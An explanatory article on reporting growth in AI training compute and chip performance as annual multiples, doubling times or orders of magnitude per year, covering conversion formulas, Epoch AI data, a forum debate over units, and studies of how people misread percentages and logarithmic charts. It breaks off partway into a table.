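# Orders of magnitude per year: how growth rates in AI compute and hardware are reported and compared

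## The three ways to state a growth rate, and how to convert them

Many quantities that describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) grow or shrink by a roughly constant factor each year. For example, training runs take more computation, and a dollar spent on chips buys more of it. Researchers and forecasters report this growth in three ways. The annual multiple is the factor by which a quantity grows in one year, such as 5× a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at a steady rate. Orders of magnitude per year, or OOMs per year, count factors of ten, so 10× a year is 1 OOM a year.

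Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a public dashboard from a research institute that collects data on AI, gives the same rate in all three units. Since 2020, the computation used to train frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown 5× a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Each figure can be calculated from any of the others, but the units work differently when someone combines two rates, inverts a rate or rounds it, which is part of why forecasters disagree about which one to publish.

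The quantity that grows is usually a count of FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs each second, written FLOP/s. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" with a small s is normally a plural, while "FLOPS" in capitals normally means operations per second.

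A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds (about 116 days) performs 10^22 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips perform 10^26 FLOP. Real training runs never keep every chip fully busy, and at 40% of the rated speed the total is 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Order of magnitude, loosely and exactly

Scientists ordinarily use "order of magnitude" loosely. Two numbers are "within an order of magnitude" of each other if the larger is less than ten times the smaller, so 1 and 9 qualify, and so do 1 and 1.02. Physicists also use the term for a single number, to mean a power of ten close to it, but conventions differ on which power. The base-10 logarithm of 4,000,000 is 6.602, so its order of magnitude is 6 if the decimals are dropped and 7 if the logarithm is rounded. In this loose sense, growth of 5× a year can only be described as less than an order of magnitude.

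In AI growth rates, an OOM is an exact unit and can be fractional. The base-10 logarithm of a number, written log10, is the power of ten that equals it. For example, log10 of 100 is 2, and log10 of 5 is 0.699 because 10^0.699 = 5. A change in OOMs is log10 of the ratio of the later value to the earlier one, so going from 2 to 20 is 1 OOM and going from 2 to 10 is about 0.7. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.16, the square root of ten.

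Other sciences use the same unit under other names. Engineers call it a decade or a bel (a decibel is a tenth of one), and astronomers call it a dex, which the Paris Observatory's *An Etymological Dictionary of Astronomy and Astrophysics* derives from "decimal exponent". Antognini (2014), in *What is a dex?*, explains that the term is convenient for fractions of an order of magnitude. His example is a histogram of stars by metal content, with ten bins across one order of magnitude. Each bin spans a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26, which is much less clumsy to write as "0.1 dex". The astronomer C. W. Allen proposed the term in 1948, and J. B. S. Haldane recommended it to biologists in *Nature* in 1960, without much success. People who write about AI still use "order of magnitude", shortened to OOM, but give it the exact meaning of a dex.

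### The conversion formulas

Suppose a quantity starts at x₀ and multiplies by m every year. After t years its value is

x(t) = x₀ · m^t

Taking base-10 logarithms of both sides gives

log10 x(t) = log10 x₀ + t · log10 m

Every year adds the same amount, log10 m, to the logarithm. That amount is the growth rate in OOMs per year:

r = log10 m, and in the other direction m = 10^r

The logarithm plotted against time is a straight line with slope r, so researchers estimate r by fitting a line to the logarithms of their data.

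The doubling time T is the time at which m^T equals 2. Taking logarithms again, T · r = log10 2 = 0.301, and so

T = 0.301 / r in years, or 3.61 / r in months

Training compute grows by 0.699 OOMs per year, so it doubles every 3.61 / 0.699 = 5.2 months. Conversely, dividing 3.61 by a doubling time in months gives OOMs per year.

Given two values and their dates, the average growth rate is the logarithm of the ratio of the values divided by the number of years between them. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates of training compute for 123 notable systems. It gives a scale of about 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 and 2 × 10^14 FLOP in 2010. The ratio is about 6.7 billion, or 9.8 OOMs. Over 58 years, that is 0.17 OOMs a year, or a doubling time of 21.3 months, which matches the figure in the paper.

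| Annual multiple | Percentage increase | OOMs per year | Doubling time (months) | Time to grow tenfold (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 50% | 0.18 | 20.5 | 68 |
| 2× | 100% | 0.30 | 12 | 40 |
| 3× | 200% | 0.48 | 7.6 | 25 |
| 5× | 400% | 0.70 | 5.2 | 17 |
| 10× | 900% | 1.0 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 40× | 3,900% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 |

Many of these conversions can be done mentally by remembering that 2× a year is 0.30 orders of magnitude per year and 3× is 0.48. Multiplying growth factors adds their orders of magnitude, so 4× is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 and 6× is 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78. Dividing subtracts them, so 5×, which is 10× divided by 2, is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Doubling times are closer together at high growth rates. Going from 1.5× to 2× a year shortens the doubling time by more than eight months, while going from 10× to 40× shortens it by just over 1.3 months.

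The same formulas cover quantities that fall. If a price drops to a tenth of its level every year, m is 0.1 and r is −1. The doubling time is also negative, so people drop the minus sign and call it a halving time, here 3.6 months. If a price is said to fall "40× a year", m is 1/40, r is −1.6 and the halving time is 2.3 months.

Inverting a quantity changes only the sign of its OOM figure. On the dashboard, the computing performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, which is 0.17 OOMs a year, or a doubling time of 1.7 years. The cost of a given amount of performance has therefore changed by −0.17 OOMs a year, and its halving time is also 1.7 years. In percentages, however, performance per dollar rises 49% a year while the cost of a given amount of performance falls 33%, and a reader who sees these two numbers in different articles could easily mistake them for separate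 trends.

Percentages also make large declines hard to compare, because no price can fall by more than 100%. A 90% fall is 1 OOM, a 99% fall is 2 and a 99.9% fall is 3. The last two are only 0.9 percentage points apart, but a 99.9% fall leaves the price ten times lower than a 99% fall does.

### Combining rates

Most of the headline quantities are products of other quantities. The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the length of the run, with an allowance for idle time. If z = x · y, then the annual multiples multiply. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the OOMs per year add:

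m_z = m_x · m_y, and r_z = r_x + r_y

Doubling times do neither. Because T is 0.301/r, it is the reciprocals that add:

1/T_z = 1/T_x + 1/T_y

If two quantities each double every 12 months, their product doubles every 6 months. Doubling times are awkward to combine because they don't add, but their reciprocals, in doublings per year, add as easily as OOMs per year. Growth of 5× a year is 2.32 doublings a year, which converts to 0.70 OOMs a year when multiplied by 0.301.

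Epoch AI has broken down the growth of training compute this way for leading models from 2018 on. The OOM and month columns here are calculated from Epoch's annual multiples.

| Component | Annual multiple | OOMs per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip (FLOP/s) | 1.41× | 0.149 | 24.2 |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 0.228 | 15.9 |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 0.185 | 19.6 |
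| Product of the three | 3.65× | 0.562 | 6.4 |

The OOMs add up to the total, so a reader can check it by eye. That is hard to do with doubling times, where 24, 16 and 20 months combine to give about 6. Each component's share of the growth is its OOMs divided by the total, or roughly 40% for the number of chips, 33% for longer runs and 27% for faster chips. Epoch AI computes its shares this way, using logarithms. A multiple of 3.65× cannot be divided like this, because the sum of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 is meaningless.

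The direct estimate for training compute in the same analysis is 4.17× a year, or 0.62 OOMs, somewhat above the 3.65× from multiplying the three component trends. The two differ because Epoch AI lacks some of the component figures for some models, so each trend is fitted to a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI multiplied the components only for models with all three figures and fitted a trend to the result, it got 4.27×, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17×. A fourth factor, hardware utilization, is the share of a chip's rated speed that a run achieves. It seemed to improve by about 1.1× a year, which is 0.04 OOMs or about 7% of the total growth, but only 22 models had usable figures, and Epoch AI left it out.

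OOMs add over time as well as across components. Training compute at 0.7 OOMs a year grows by 2.1 OOMs in three years, a factor of about 125. Its growth since 2020, which the dashboard puts at a factor of roughly 10,000, is 4 OOMs, and dividing 4 by 0.7 gives a little under six years. For a monthly rate one divides by twelve: 0.058 OOMs, or about 14% a month. (Twelve months of 14% make 400% only through compounding. Added up, they make 172%.)

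Growth rates should also be averaged in OOMs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since, according to Epoch AI. One year at 6× and two at 2.5× give total growth of 37.5×. The plain average of the three multiples is 3.67×, which over three years would give 49×. The average in OOMs is 0.525 a year, or 3.35×, which over three years gives the correct total.

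### Why percentages fail at high rates

Percentages are the everyday way to state growth and they do no harm when growth is slow. Two increases in a row, a and b, written as fractions, compound to

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

Two successive growth rates a and b combine to a + b + ab, so adding the percentages leaves out the term ab. *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia, 1980 discussion paper; journal article 1985) gives examples from economics in which this term is small. Two rises of 5% make 10.25%, not 10%. If the price and the volume of a good both rise by 10%, its total value rises by 21%, not 20%.

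AI growth rates are nowhere near that range. The dashboard's 2.5× a year for new computing power is an increase of 150%, and its 1.49× for performance per dollar is an increase of 49%. The two percentages add up to 199%. The multiples give 2.5 × 1.49 = 3.725, an increase of about 272%, so the neglected term is worth more than 73 percentage points. In OOMs the sum is 0.398 + 0.173 = 0.571, which converts back to 3.725× exactly. (These two rates serve only to show the arithmetic. The growth in computing power sold already includes the gain in what each dollar buys, so nobody should multiply them to forecast anything.)

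People often add successive percentage changes by mistake, even when money is at stake. In *When Two Plus Two Is Not Equal to Four*, Chen and Rao (2007) found that consumers summed percentages as if they were whole numbers in three studies, the last in a real shop.

Percentage increases above 100 are also easy to misread. "Up 200%" means that the new value is three times the old one, but many readers take it to mean twice. *The Off by 100% Bias* (Fisher and Mormann, 2022) reports six studies with 2,395 participants, plus eleven supplementary studies, and finds that consumers systematically underestimate changes of this size. Told that a cordless vacuum cleaner runs "125% longer", many think it runs for 125% of the usual time rather than 225%. The participants were judging consumer products, and readers of AI forecasts may be more careful with numbers. But any growth rate above 2× a year is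 an increase of more than 100%, and writing it as a multiple, such as "3×", avoids the confusion.

The usual shortcut for doubling times, dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate, also becomes inaccurate at high growth rates. It gives a good estimate in years when growth is below about 25% a year. At 49% it gives 1.4 years instead of 1.7, and at 400% it gives about two months instead of five.

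### Why the logarithm is singled out

Törnqvist and colleagues asked whether some other measure of relative change would avoid these difficulties, and they proved that only one kind does.

Any sensible measure of change should be zero when nothing has changed, positive for a rise and negative for a fall. It should increase smoothly as the new value increases. It should also not depend on the unit of measurement, so that a change in height comes out the same in centimeters and in inches. Because of this last condition, the measure can depend only on the ratio of the new value y to the old value x, so we can write it as H(y/x).

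Many formulas pass, including the ordinary percentage change, (y − x)/x, and the natural logarithm of the ratio, ln(y/x). Others divide y − x by the average of the two values or by the larger of them.

Two further requirements narrow the choice of measure. A measure is symmetric if reversing a change only reverses the sign, so that H(x/y) = −H(y/x). The ordinary percentage is not symmetric, since a good priced at 250 marks costs 25% more than one priced at 200, while the cheaper good costs only 20% less. A measure is additive if the change from x to z is the sum of the changes from x to y and from y to z.

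Dividing the change by the average of the two values gives a symmetric measure, in which a rise from 1 to 2 scores 0.67 and a fall from 2 to 1 scores −0.67. But this measure is not additive. Going from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 scores 1.33 in total, while going directly from 1 to 4 scores 1.2.

Additivity is much more demanding. Write p for the ratio y/x and q for z/y. The ratio for the whole move is then pq, and additivity requires

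H(pq) = H(p) + H(q)

for all positive p and q. Mathematicians have long known the continuous solutions to this equation, and they are all of the form H(p) = c · ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm and c is a constant. So every additive measure of relative change is a logarithm, up to the choice of scale. Symmetry comes free, because a move from x to y and back to x has to add up to zero.

The proof does not determine c. Törnqvist and colleagues set it to 1, which gives the natural logarithm, so that the measure agrees with the ordinary percentage for very small changes. They proposed multiplying the measure by 100 and calling the result a log-percentage. A rise from 80 to 90 is 12.5% in ordinary percentages and 11.8 in log-percentages. In their example, Finland's export prices rose 12.3% from 1978 to 1979, export volume rose 9.9%, and total export value rose 23.4%. In log-percentages,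 these changes are 11.6, 9.4 and 21.0, and the first two add up to the third.

OOMs are natural logarithms multiplied by c = 0.434, so they are symmetric and additive but don't match small percentage changes: a 1% rise is about 0.01 on the natural scale and 0.0043 OOMs. Cole (2000), who brought Törnqvist and colleagues' result into medical statistics, argued for natural logarithms over base-10 ones. Their agreement with small percentages is useful for modest differences between groups of patients, but matters little for AI growth rates. The agreement breaks down well below 5× a year, which is an increase of 400% and 161 in log-percentages. Base 10 at least lets a reader convert whole OOMs into zeros. Törnqvist and colleagues similarly note that people chose the constants in the decibel and Richter scales to give numbers of a convenient size.

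The theorem holds only for quantities where ratios matter more than differences. Absolute change is also symmetric and additive (going from 10 to 12 to 15 adds 2 and then 3, for a total of 5), so only the condition about units rules it out. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (Brauen, Erpf and Wasem, 2020) later built a family of additive measures that ranges from absolute change to the logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm is the right measure for FLOP, dollars and chips, but it may not be for a score in points. The dashboard reports the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, as rising 14 points a year, and gives no multiple or OOMs for it.

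### What rounding costs

Growth rates for AI trends are mostly between 0.1 and 2 OOMs a year, and authors often round them to one decimal place. A reported rate of 0.2 OOMs a year could therefore be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. That range corresponds to annual growth of 1.41× to 1.78×, or doubling times of 24 to 14 months.

The tables of Sevilla and colleagues show the effect of rounding because they print slopes beside doubling times. They list a slope of 0.2 OOMs a year both for data up to 2009 and for data up to 2011, although the doubling times are 21.3 and 19.6 months. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference. The doubling time is 5.6 months if the later trend starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012, but the slopes fall on either side of 0.65 and appear as 0.7 and 0.6. Converting those rounded slopes gives growth of 5.0× and 4.0× a year, while the doubling times imply 4.4×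 and 4.3×. The paper's conclusion also gives an 18-month doubling time for the era before 2010, against 21.3 months in its main table. The rounded slope of 0.2 converts to 18 months, though that may be a coincidence.

Rounding affects other units too. "5× a year", rounded to the nearest whole number, covers 4.5× to 5.5×, which is about as wide as the 4.5× to 5.6× covered by "0.7 OOMs a year". Rounding OOMs to one decimal is a problem when growth is slow. The rounding range is always 0.1 OOMs wide, a factor of 1.26 in the annual multiple, which is tolerable for something that grows fivefold a year but serious for something that grows by 50%. A second decimal mostly fixes this. For example, the dashboard's 0.17 for performance per dollar means between 1.46× and 1.50×.

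The error also grows with the length of the forecast, because the uncertainty in OOMs adds up each year. Over ten years, "0.2 OOMs a year" could mean anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 OOMs, or growth of 32× to 316×.

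## The debate at Epoch AI over which unit to use

On 15 September 2023 Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, wrote that people there had spent months debating how to report the growth of quantities such as training compute. His post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Jaime Sevilla's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he had started in 2021. Sevilla wanted to use OOMs per year, which he admitted was an unusual choice. He called doubling times, by then the standard in AI forecasting, "absolutely horrid" to calculate with. He also had doubts about percentages, because when he told people that models had grown by 200%, some thought he meant that models had doubled in size, a mistake much like that of the consumers Fisher and Mormann studied.

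### Sevilla's case for OOMs

Sevilla's first example is the compute in a training run, which equals the amount spent multiplied by the FLOP that each dollar buys. Suppose spending doubles every 0.6 years and FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. In one year, spending goes through 1/0.6 = 1.67 doublings and FLOP per dollar through 1/2.5 = 0.40. Together they make 2.07 doublings a year, so compute doubles every 1/2.07 = 0.48 years. He argued that hardly anyone can do this mentally. In OOMs, the two rates are 0.50 and 0.12 a year, and compute grows by their sum, 0.62 OOMs a year, or about 4.2× a year.

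In a footnote he added that doubling times are very sensitive to noise in the data. Epoch AI's staff once suspected a mistake in a set of estimates because the estimates ranged from days to years.

His second example is the calculation he does most often, of how long AI developers will take to get from today's largest training runs to some threshold. He put the largest runs of 2023 at 10^25 FLOP and the threshold at 10^30, a gap of 5 OOMs. He was counting effective compute, which treats better training methods as if they were additional computation. If hardware contributes 0.4 OOMs a year, investment 0.1 and algorithms 0.5, the total is 1.0 OOM a year and crossing the gap takes five years.

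Sevilla then wrote that if investment stopped growing, the pace would halve and the crossing would take 10 years, which contradicts his own figures. Investment accounts for only a tenth of the growth in those figures, so freezing it would leave 0.9 OOMs a year, and the crossing would take 5.6 years. The pace would halve only if algorithmic progress stopped. He may have swapped the figures for hardware and investment, since spending grows about four times as fast as FLOP per dollar in his first example. But even with investment at 0.4 OOMs a year, freezing it would leave 0.6, and the crossing would take 8.3 years.

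The same forecast in other units shows how much easier the slip is to catch in OOMs.

| Source of growth | OOMs per year | Doublings per year | Annual multiple | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.4 | 1.33 | 2.51× | 9.0 |
| Investment | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.26× | 36.1 |
| Algorithms | 0.5 | 1.66 | 3.16× | 7.2 |
| All three | 1.0 | 3.32 | 10× | 3.6 |
| All except investment | 0.9 | 2.99 | 7.94× | 4.0 |

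Few people would notice the error in a claim that stopping a quantity that doubles every 36 months lengthens the combined doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2. The error is obvious in orders of magnitude per year, where the same claim is that taking 0.1 away from 1.0 halves it.

### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was then running the Alignment Research Center, replied the same day. (The account name is Paul_Christiano, and he refers to "my definitional choice for slow takeoff", which Sevilla had attacked in another footnote. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Sevilla blamed doubling times for what he considered a terrible definition. Christiano said he would probably defend it, but that it was a different topic.)

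Christiano agreed that growth should be reported as change per unit of time rather than time per unit of change, because changes per unit of time can be added. He also agreed that percentages are terrible for rates above 50%. But he mildly preferred doublings per year to OOMs per year. He considered one doubling a year a natural unit because it is already fast growth, and he thought people find it easier to talk about several doublings than a fraction of an OOM. He noted that English has a word for doubling but not for growing by an OOM, and he thought the arithmetic was easier with doublings.

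The brief proposal to use doublings per year has merit. Doublings per year add just as OOMs per year do, as the table shows, so Sevilla's complaint about doubling times is not a reason to prefer OOMs. Doublings also give conveniently sized numbers for the rates on Epoch AI's dashboard. Training compute grows by 2.3 doublings a year, the computing power of newly sold chips by 1.3 and chip performance per dollar by 0.6. Rounding to one decimal place also loses less precision, because a tenth of a doubling is a factor of 1.07, while a tenth of an OOM is a factor of 1.26.

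Doublings make it harder to work out how far apart two FLOP counts are, which is the calculation Sevilla cares about most. People write large FLOP counts as powers of ten, so it is easy to see that 10^25 and 10^30 are 5 OOMs apart, but finding that they are 16.6 doublings apart takes a logarithm. Christiano conceded that people might find factors of ten so much more intuitive that OOMs are the better choice. He expected this to be truer of policy makers than of machine-learning researchers, though researchers too are used to quoting big numbers in scientific notation.

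The next morning, a commenter signing as Gavin argued that people can handle "2 OOMs" but very few will correctly interpret "0.1 OOMs", a figure that Epoch AI had recently used in a headline. Half an OOM is a factor of 3.16, but a reader who has just learned that an OOM is a factor of ten could easily take half of one to be a factor of five. The objection applies to every growth rate that the dashboard now gives in OOMs, since all of them (0.7, 0.40 and 0.17) are fractions.

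Gavin proposed the annual multiple, with a second number to show how it compounds, such as 1.4× a year, or 28× a decade (the correct figure is closer to 29×). The second number makes up for a weakness of multiples, since 1.4× a year sounds modest until the reader raises it to the tenth power.

Sevilla answered that the dashboard already used annual multiples by default and that the public would interpret them better. He still thought OOMs were nicer for mental arithmetic. He also argued that people who hear that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 100× more compute than GPT-3 imagine a model that is 100 times better, whereas "2 OOMs more compute" gives them a better picture of the improvement to expect. He added that he might be wrong about this, but that multiples were still better than doubling times.

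The better unit depends on what the reader wants to know. If each tenfold increase in compute brings a roughly equal step in capability, then counting tenfold increases is a reasonable way to measure progress, and the raw multiple is a poor one. But compute also requires money and electricity, and the multiple is the right measure for those. At a fixed price, a training run with 2 OOMs more compute costs 100 times as much, which a reader who sees only the number 2 may not grasp. Neither Sevilla nor his critics cited any evidence about how readers respond to either unit.

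### What Epoch AI did with its dashboard

Epoch AI launched the dashboard in 2023, explaining in its announcement that collecting the figures in one place would let people compare trends and see what drives them. For example, they could verify that better hardware and rising investment drive the growth of training compute. This involves adding two growth rates, which is what Sevilla wanted OOMs for.

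The staff did not settle on a single unit. By June 2024 Epoch AI's dashboard, then titled *Machine Learning Trends*, had a switch that let readers choose how to display growth values. The written summaries beside the charts used yearly multiples for some trends and doubling times for others, but never OOMs. Training compute grew 4–5× a year and training costs 2–3× a year, while the speed of machine-learning chips doubled every 2.3 years and their memory capacity every 4 years. Comparing compute with chip speed therefore required a conversion. In OOMs, training compute grew 0.60 to 0.70 a year and chip speed 0.13, so compute was growing about five times as fast.

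The dashboard still has the switch, and Epoch AI now states each headline growth rate in all three units, including Sevilla's and the doubling times he wanted to abandon. The chart headings further down give growth in computing power as a multiple and growth in chip performance per dollar as a percentage, 49% a year.

The multiple is also the easiest of the three to remember. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), an interview on the AI risk research podcast AXRP, the host asked which numbers to put on flashcards to get a quantitative sense of the field. Sevilla began with the yearly increase in training compute. Someone can memorize and use "5× a year" without knowing any logarithms, although they will need one to combine it with another rate.

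### Percentages against doubling times

Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people read growth rates, many of them during the COVID-19 pandemic. None of the experiments described here used data on AI or compared OOMs per year with annual multiples, so they apply to the debate only by analogy. But they did test doubling times, which did better than Sevilla's verdict would suggest.

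Schonger and Sele (2020) recruited 459 non-STEM students at Swiss universities for *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. They ran the experiment online on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops. Participants read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day and others that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. They also saw a slower version, with growth of 9% a day or a doubling time of eight days. Schonger and Sele randomly assigned participants to estimate either the number of cases after 30 days or the time until the country had a million cases, and asked them not to use a calculator.

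| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, percentage | Median answer, doubling time | Underestimated growth, percentage | Underestimated growth, doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% | 41% |
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42% | 21% |
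| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 | 54% | 28% |

In every row, fewer people underestimated growth when they were given a doubling time. On the first question, the median answer was too low by 1.8 OOMs with percentages and by 0.6 with doubling times. The numbers in that question suit doubling times, because 30 days is exactly ten three-day doublings and many people know that ten doublings make about a thousand. But the advantage was about as large at the slower rate, where 30 days is an inconvenient 3.75 doublings.

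The first question would have been even easier in OOMs for anyone who knew the unit. Growth of 26% a day is 0.10 OOMs a day, or 3 OOMs in 30 days, which takes about a thousand cases to about a million. Schonger and Sele did not test this, and OOMs would help only readers who are comfortable with 0.1 OOMs, the figure Gavin expected most people to misread.

The results also show that the quantity people estimate matters at least as much as the unit. When growth was given as a percentage, 90% of participants underestimated the number of cases under fast growth, but only 42% overestimated the time until the country reached a million. Sevilla's favorite calculation also estimates a time, the number of years until training runs reach a threshold, so forecasters who use it may already be avoiding some of the bias.

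The participants were a reasonable stand-in for future policy makers. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele's second article on the same data, reports that the median participant was 23 and that the most common subjects were law, medicine and architecture. Most also knew about the problem. Of those who answered the questions about case numbers, 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling-time group believed that most other participants had guessed too low.

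### Comparing two growth rates

Sevilla objected to doubling times mainly because they are hard to combine. The Swiss experiment instead had participants compare two rates, by estimating what the country would gain from slowing the disease. One group was told that growth would fall from 26% a day to 9%, and the other that the doubling time would rise from three days to eight. The slowdown avoids about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median estimate was 8,600 in the percentage group and 82,000 in the doubling-time group. The estimates were too low for 94% of the percentage group and 87% of the doubling-time group, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked how much time the country would gain before reaching a million cases, the doubling-time group gave a median of 50 days, which is correct, and the percentage group gave a median of 60.

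There is still reason to expect people to have trouble comparing changes in doubling times, because a doubling time is the reciprocal of a growth rate, just as miles per gallon is the reciprocal of gallons per mile. The fuel used over a fixed distance is proportional to gallons per mile, so equal gains in miles per gallon save very different amounts of fuel. Over 10,000 miles, going from 12 to 14 miles per gallon saves 119 gallons, while going from 28 to 40 saves only 107.

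Experiments from 2008 show that people misjudge fuel savings when efficiency is given in miles per gallon. In one, 77 college students ranked five replacements of an old car with a new one by how much fuel each would save. Sixty percent ranked them by the difference in miles per gallon, and 1% ranked them correctly. In another, 171 American adults chose between two plans for improving a town's fleet, which had 100 cars of each of two types. Raising one type from 15 to 19 miles per gallon would save about 14,000 gallons a year, and raising the other from 34 to 44 would save about 6,700. Of those who saw only miles per gallon, 25% chose the plan that saved more fuel, compared with 64% of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles.

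The equivalent mistake with doubling times is to treat every cut of four months as the same acceleration. Shortening the doubling time from 24 months to 20 adds 0.03 OOMs a year, while shortening it from 8 months to 4 adds 0.45, 15 times as much. That readers of AI forecasts make this mistake is a guess based on the car experiments. The Swiss students did better with doubling times than with percentages, but they compared a single pair of rates and never had to decide which of two accelerations was larger.

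The fleet experiment also offers some support for Gavin's idea of a second number. The people who did well saw both units together, whereas a reader of Epoch AI's dashboard has to flip a switch to see the second one.

### What people see on logarithmic charts

The natural way to picture OOMs is a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady exponential growth is a straight line. People who cannot read these charts will probably find the unit difficult too.

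Many people cannot read logarithmic charts correctly, at least for some purposes. For *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed 2,074 US residents a chart of total COVID-19 deaths in the country up to 18 April 2020. About half saw it on a logarithmic scale and the rest on a linear one. The researchers then asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 April and 12 April. Their blog post on the experiment, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), reports that 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. On a similar question about an invented disease, the figures were about 92% and 10% (calculated from the regression in the paper). Both groups were about equally confident in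 their answers.

The logarithmic curve was flattening in April because deaths were growing by a smaller factor each week, even though each week still added more deaths than the one before. Readers who took the flatter line to mean fewer new deaths would get the question wrong. They could make the same mistake when AI growth is reported in OOMs. Chipmakers are selling more computing power than ever, but someone who hears that growth in newly sold computing power has fallen from 0.78 to 0.40 OOMs a year since 2023 could think sales are shrinking.

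The logarithmic group also made worse predictions. When both groups were asked to predict the total number of deaths one week later, the logarithmic group's average answer was 71,250 and the linear group's was 63,429. The actual number was 54,256. About 30% of the logarithmic group and 41% of the linear group gave predictions within the range the researchers counted as accurate, again according to the regression.

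A reader named Geoffrey commented on the blog post that these questions favor linear charts because they all concern changes over a week or so, which anyone can judge from the slope. He thought a logarithmic chart might do better for judging whether the spread had slowed, or how many deaths to expect in four weeks. He also noted that the linear axis had a mark every 10,000 deaths, while the logarithmic axis had none between 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers replied that they could not rule this out.

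Later work has largely vindicated him. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed because some had asked people to describe a chart and others to predict from it. They analyzed answers from 95 students in Vilnius, about half in foreign languages and half in computer science, who saw invented case numbers for three countries on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. On the three questions about describing the chart, 86%, 95% and 93% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 42%, 42% and 54% of the logarithmic group. When asked to predict which of two other countries a third would come to resemble, 96% of the logarithmic group answered correctly, compared with 60% of the linear group.

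One of their questions is close to a direct test of Gavin's objection to fractional OOMs. Students had to read a value halfway between the gridlines for 100 and 1,000. Half an OOM above 100 is 316, so the correct choice was 300, but many in the logarithmic group chose 500, apparently reading half an OOM as half the distance to the next number. A technical education evidently does not prevent this mistake, since computer science students made it more often than language students (62% against 31%), although with groups this small the difference may be due to chance.

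The evidence on numerical predictions is more mixed. When Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked for the number of cases on a later day, the linear group guessed too low and the logarithmic group too high. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found a clearer advantage for logarithmic charts. Its 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of five invented epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. When cases grew by an average of 31% a day, estimates from logarithmic charts were close to correct, while estimates from linear charts were too low. At the faster growth rates, estimates from linear charts were worst when the axis ran to 10,000, which compressed the early part of the curve near the bottom.

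Two differences may explain why Romano and colleagues found the opposite. They showed each participant only one scale, whereas Hutzler and colleagues showed every volunteer charts on both, which let people compare them. The invented epidemics also kept growing fast, but growth in US deaths was slowing markedly by mid-April, so anyone who extended the earlier slope of the logarithmic curve would predict too many deaths. Training compute is more like the invented epidemics in this respect, because it has grown at a fairly steady rate for years.

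It is less clear whether a chart's scale changes what people want done about a trend. In the American experiment, the group shown the logarithmic chart expected more deaths but said they were less worried, though this difference was weak until the researchers adjusted for participants' other characteristics. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi et al., 2020) found that the choice of scale made no difference to support for confinement among 2,500 Canadians surveyed in early April 2020.

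People can also quickly learn to read a logarithmic scale. After the first round of questions, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave their students a short explanation of the scale they had been using. Errors fell on both scales, and fell more among the computer science students, who had done no better than the others beforehand. This favors OOMs for people who work with growth rates every week, since they need to learn the unit only once. Epoch AI's choice of the annual multiple is probably right for someone who sees a single growth rate in a headline, since that reader will not have had the explanation.

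## Training compute of frontier models

Published estimates of growth in training compute range from under 1.5× to 11.5× a year. The estimates are based on much the same method and overlapping data. They differ mostly because they cover different models and different years.

### Fitting a line to the logarithms

A growth estimate starts from a list of models with their release dates and training compute in FLOP. Companies rarely publish the compute figure, so researchers calculate it. They either count the operations needed to process one training example and multiply by the number of examples, or they work from the chips, the length of the run and an assumed utilization. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gives both calculations for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Two chips rated at 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each ran for five to six days, which at 33% utilization comes to about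 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting operations gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

The next step is to take logarithms. Three models from a list kept by Epoch AI are enough to show the procedure.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | log10 of compute | Years after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
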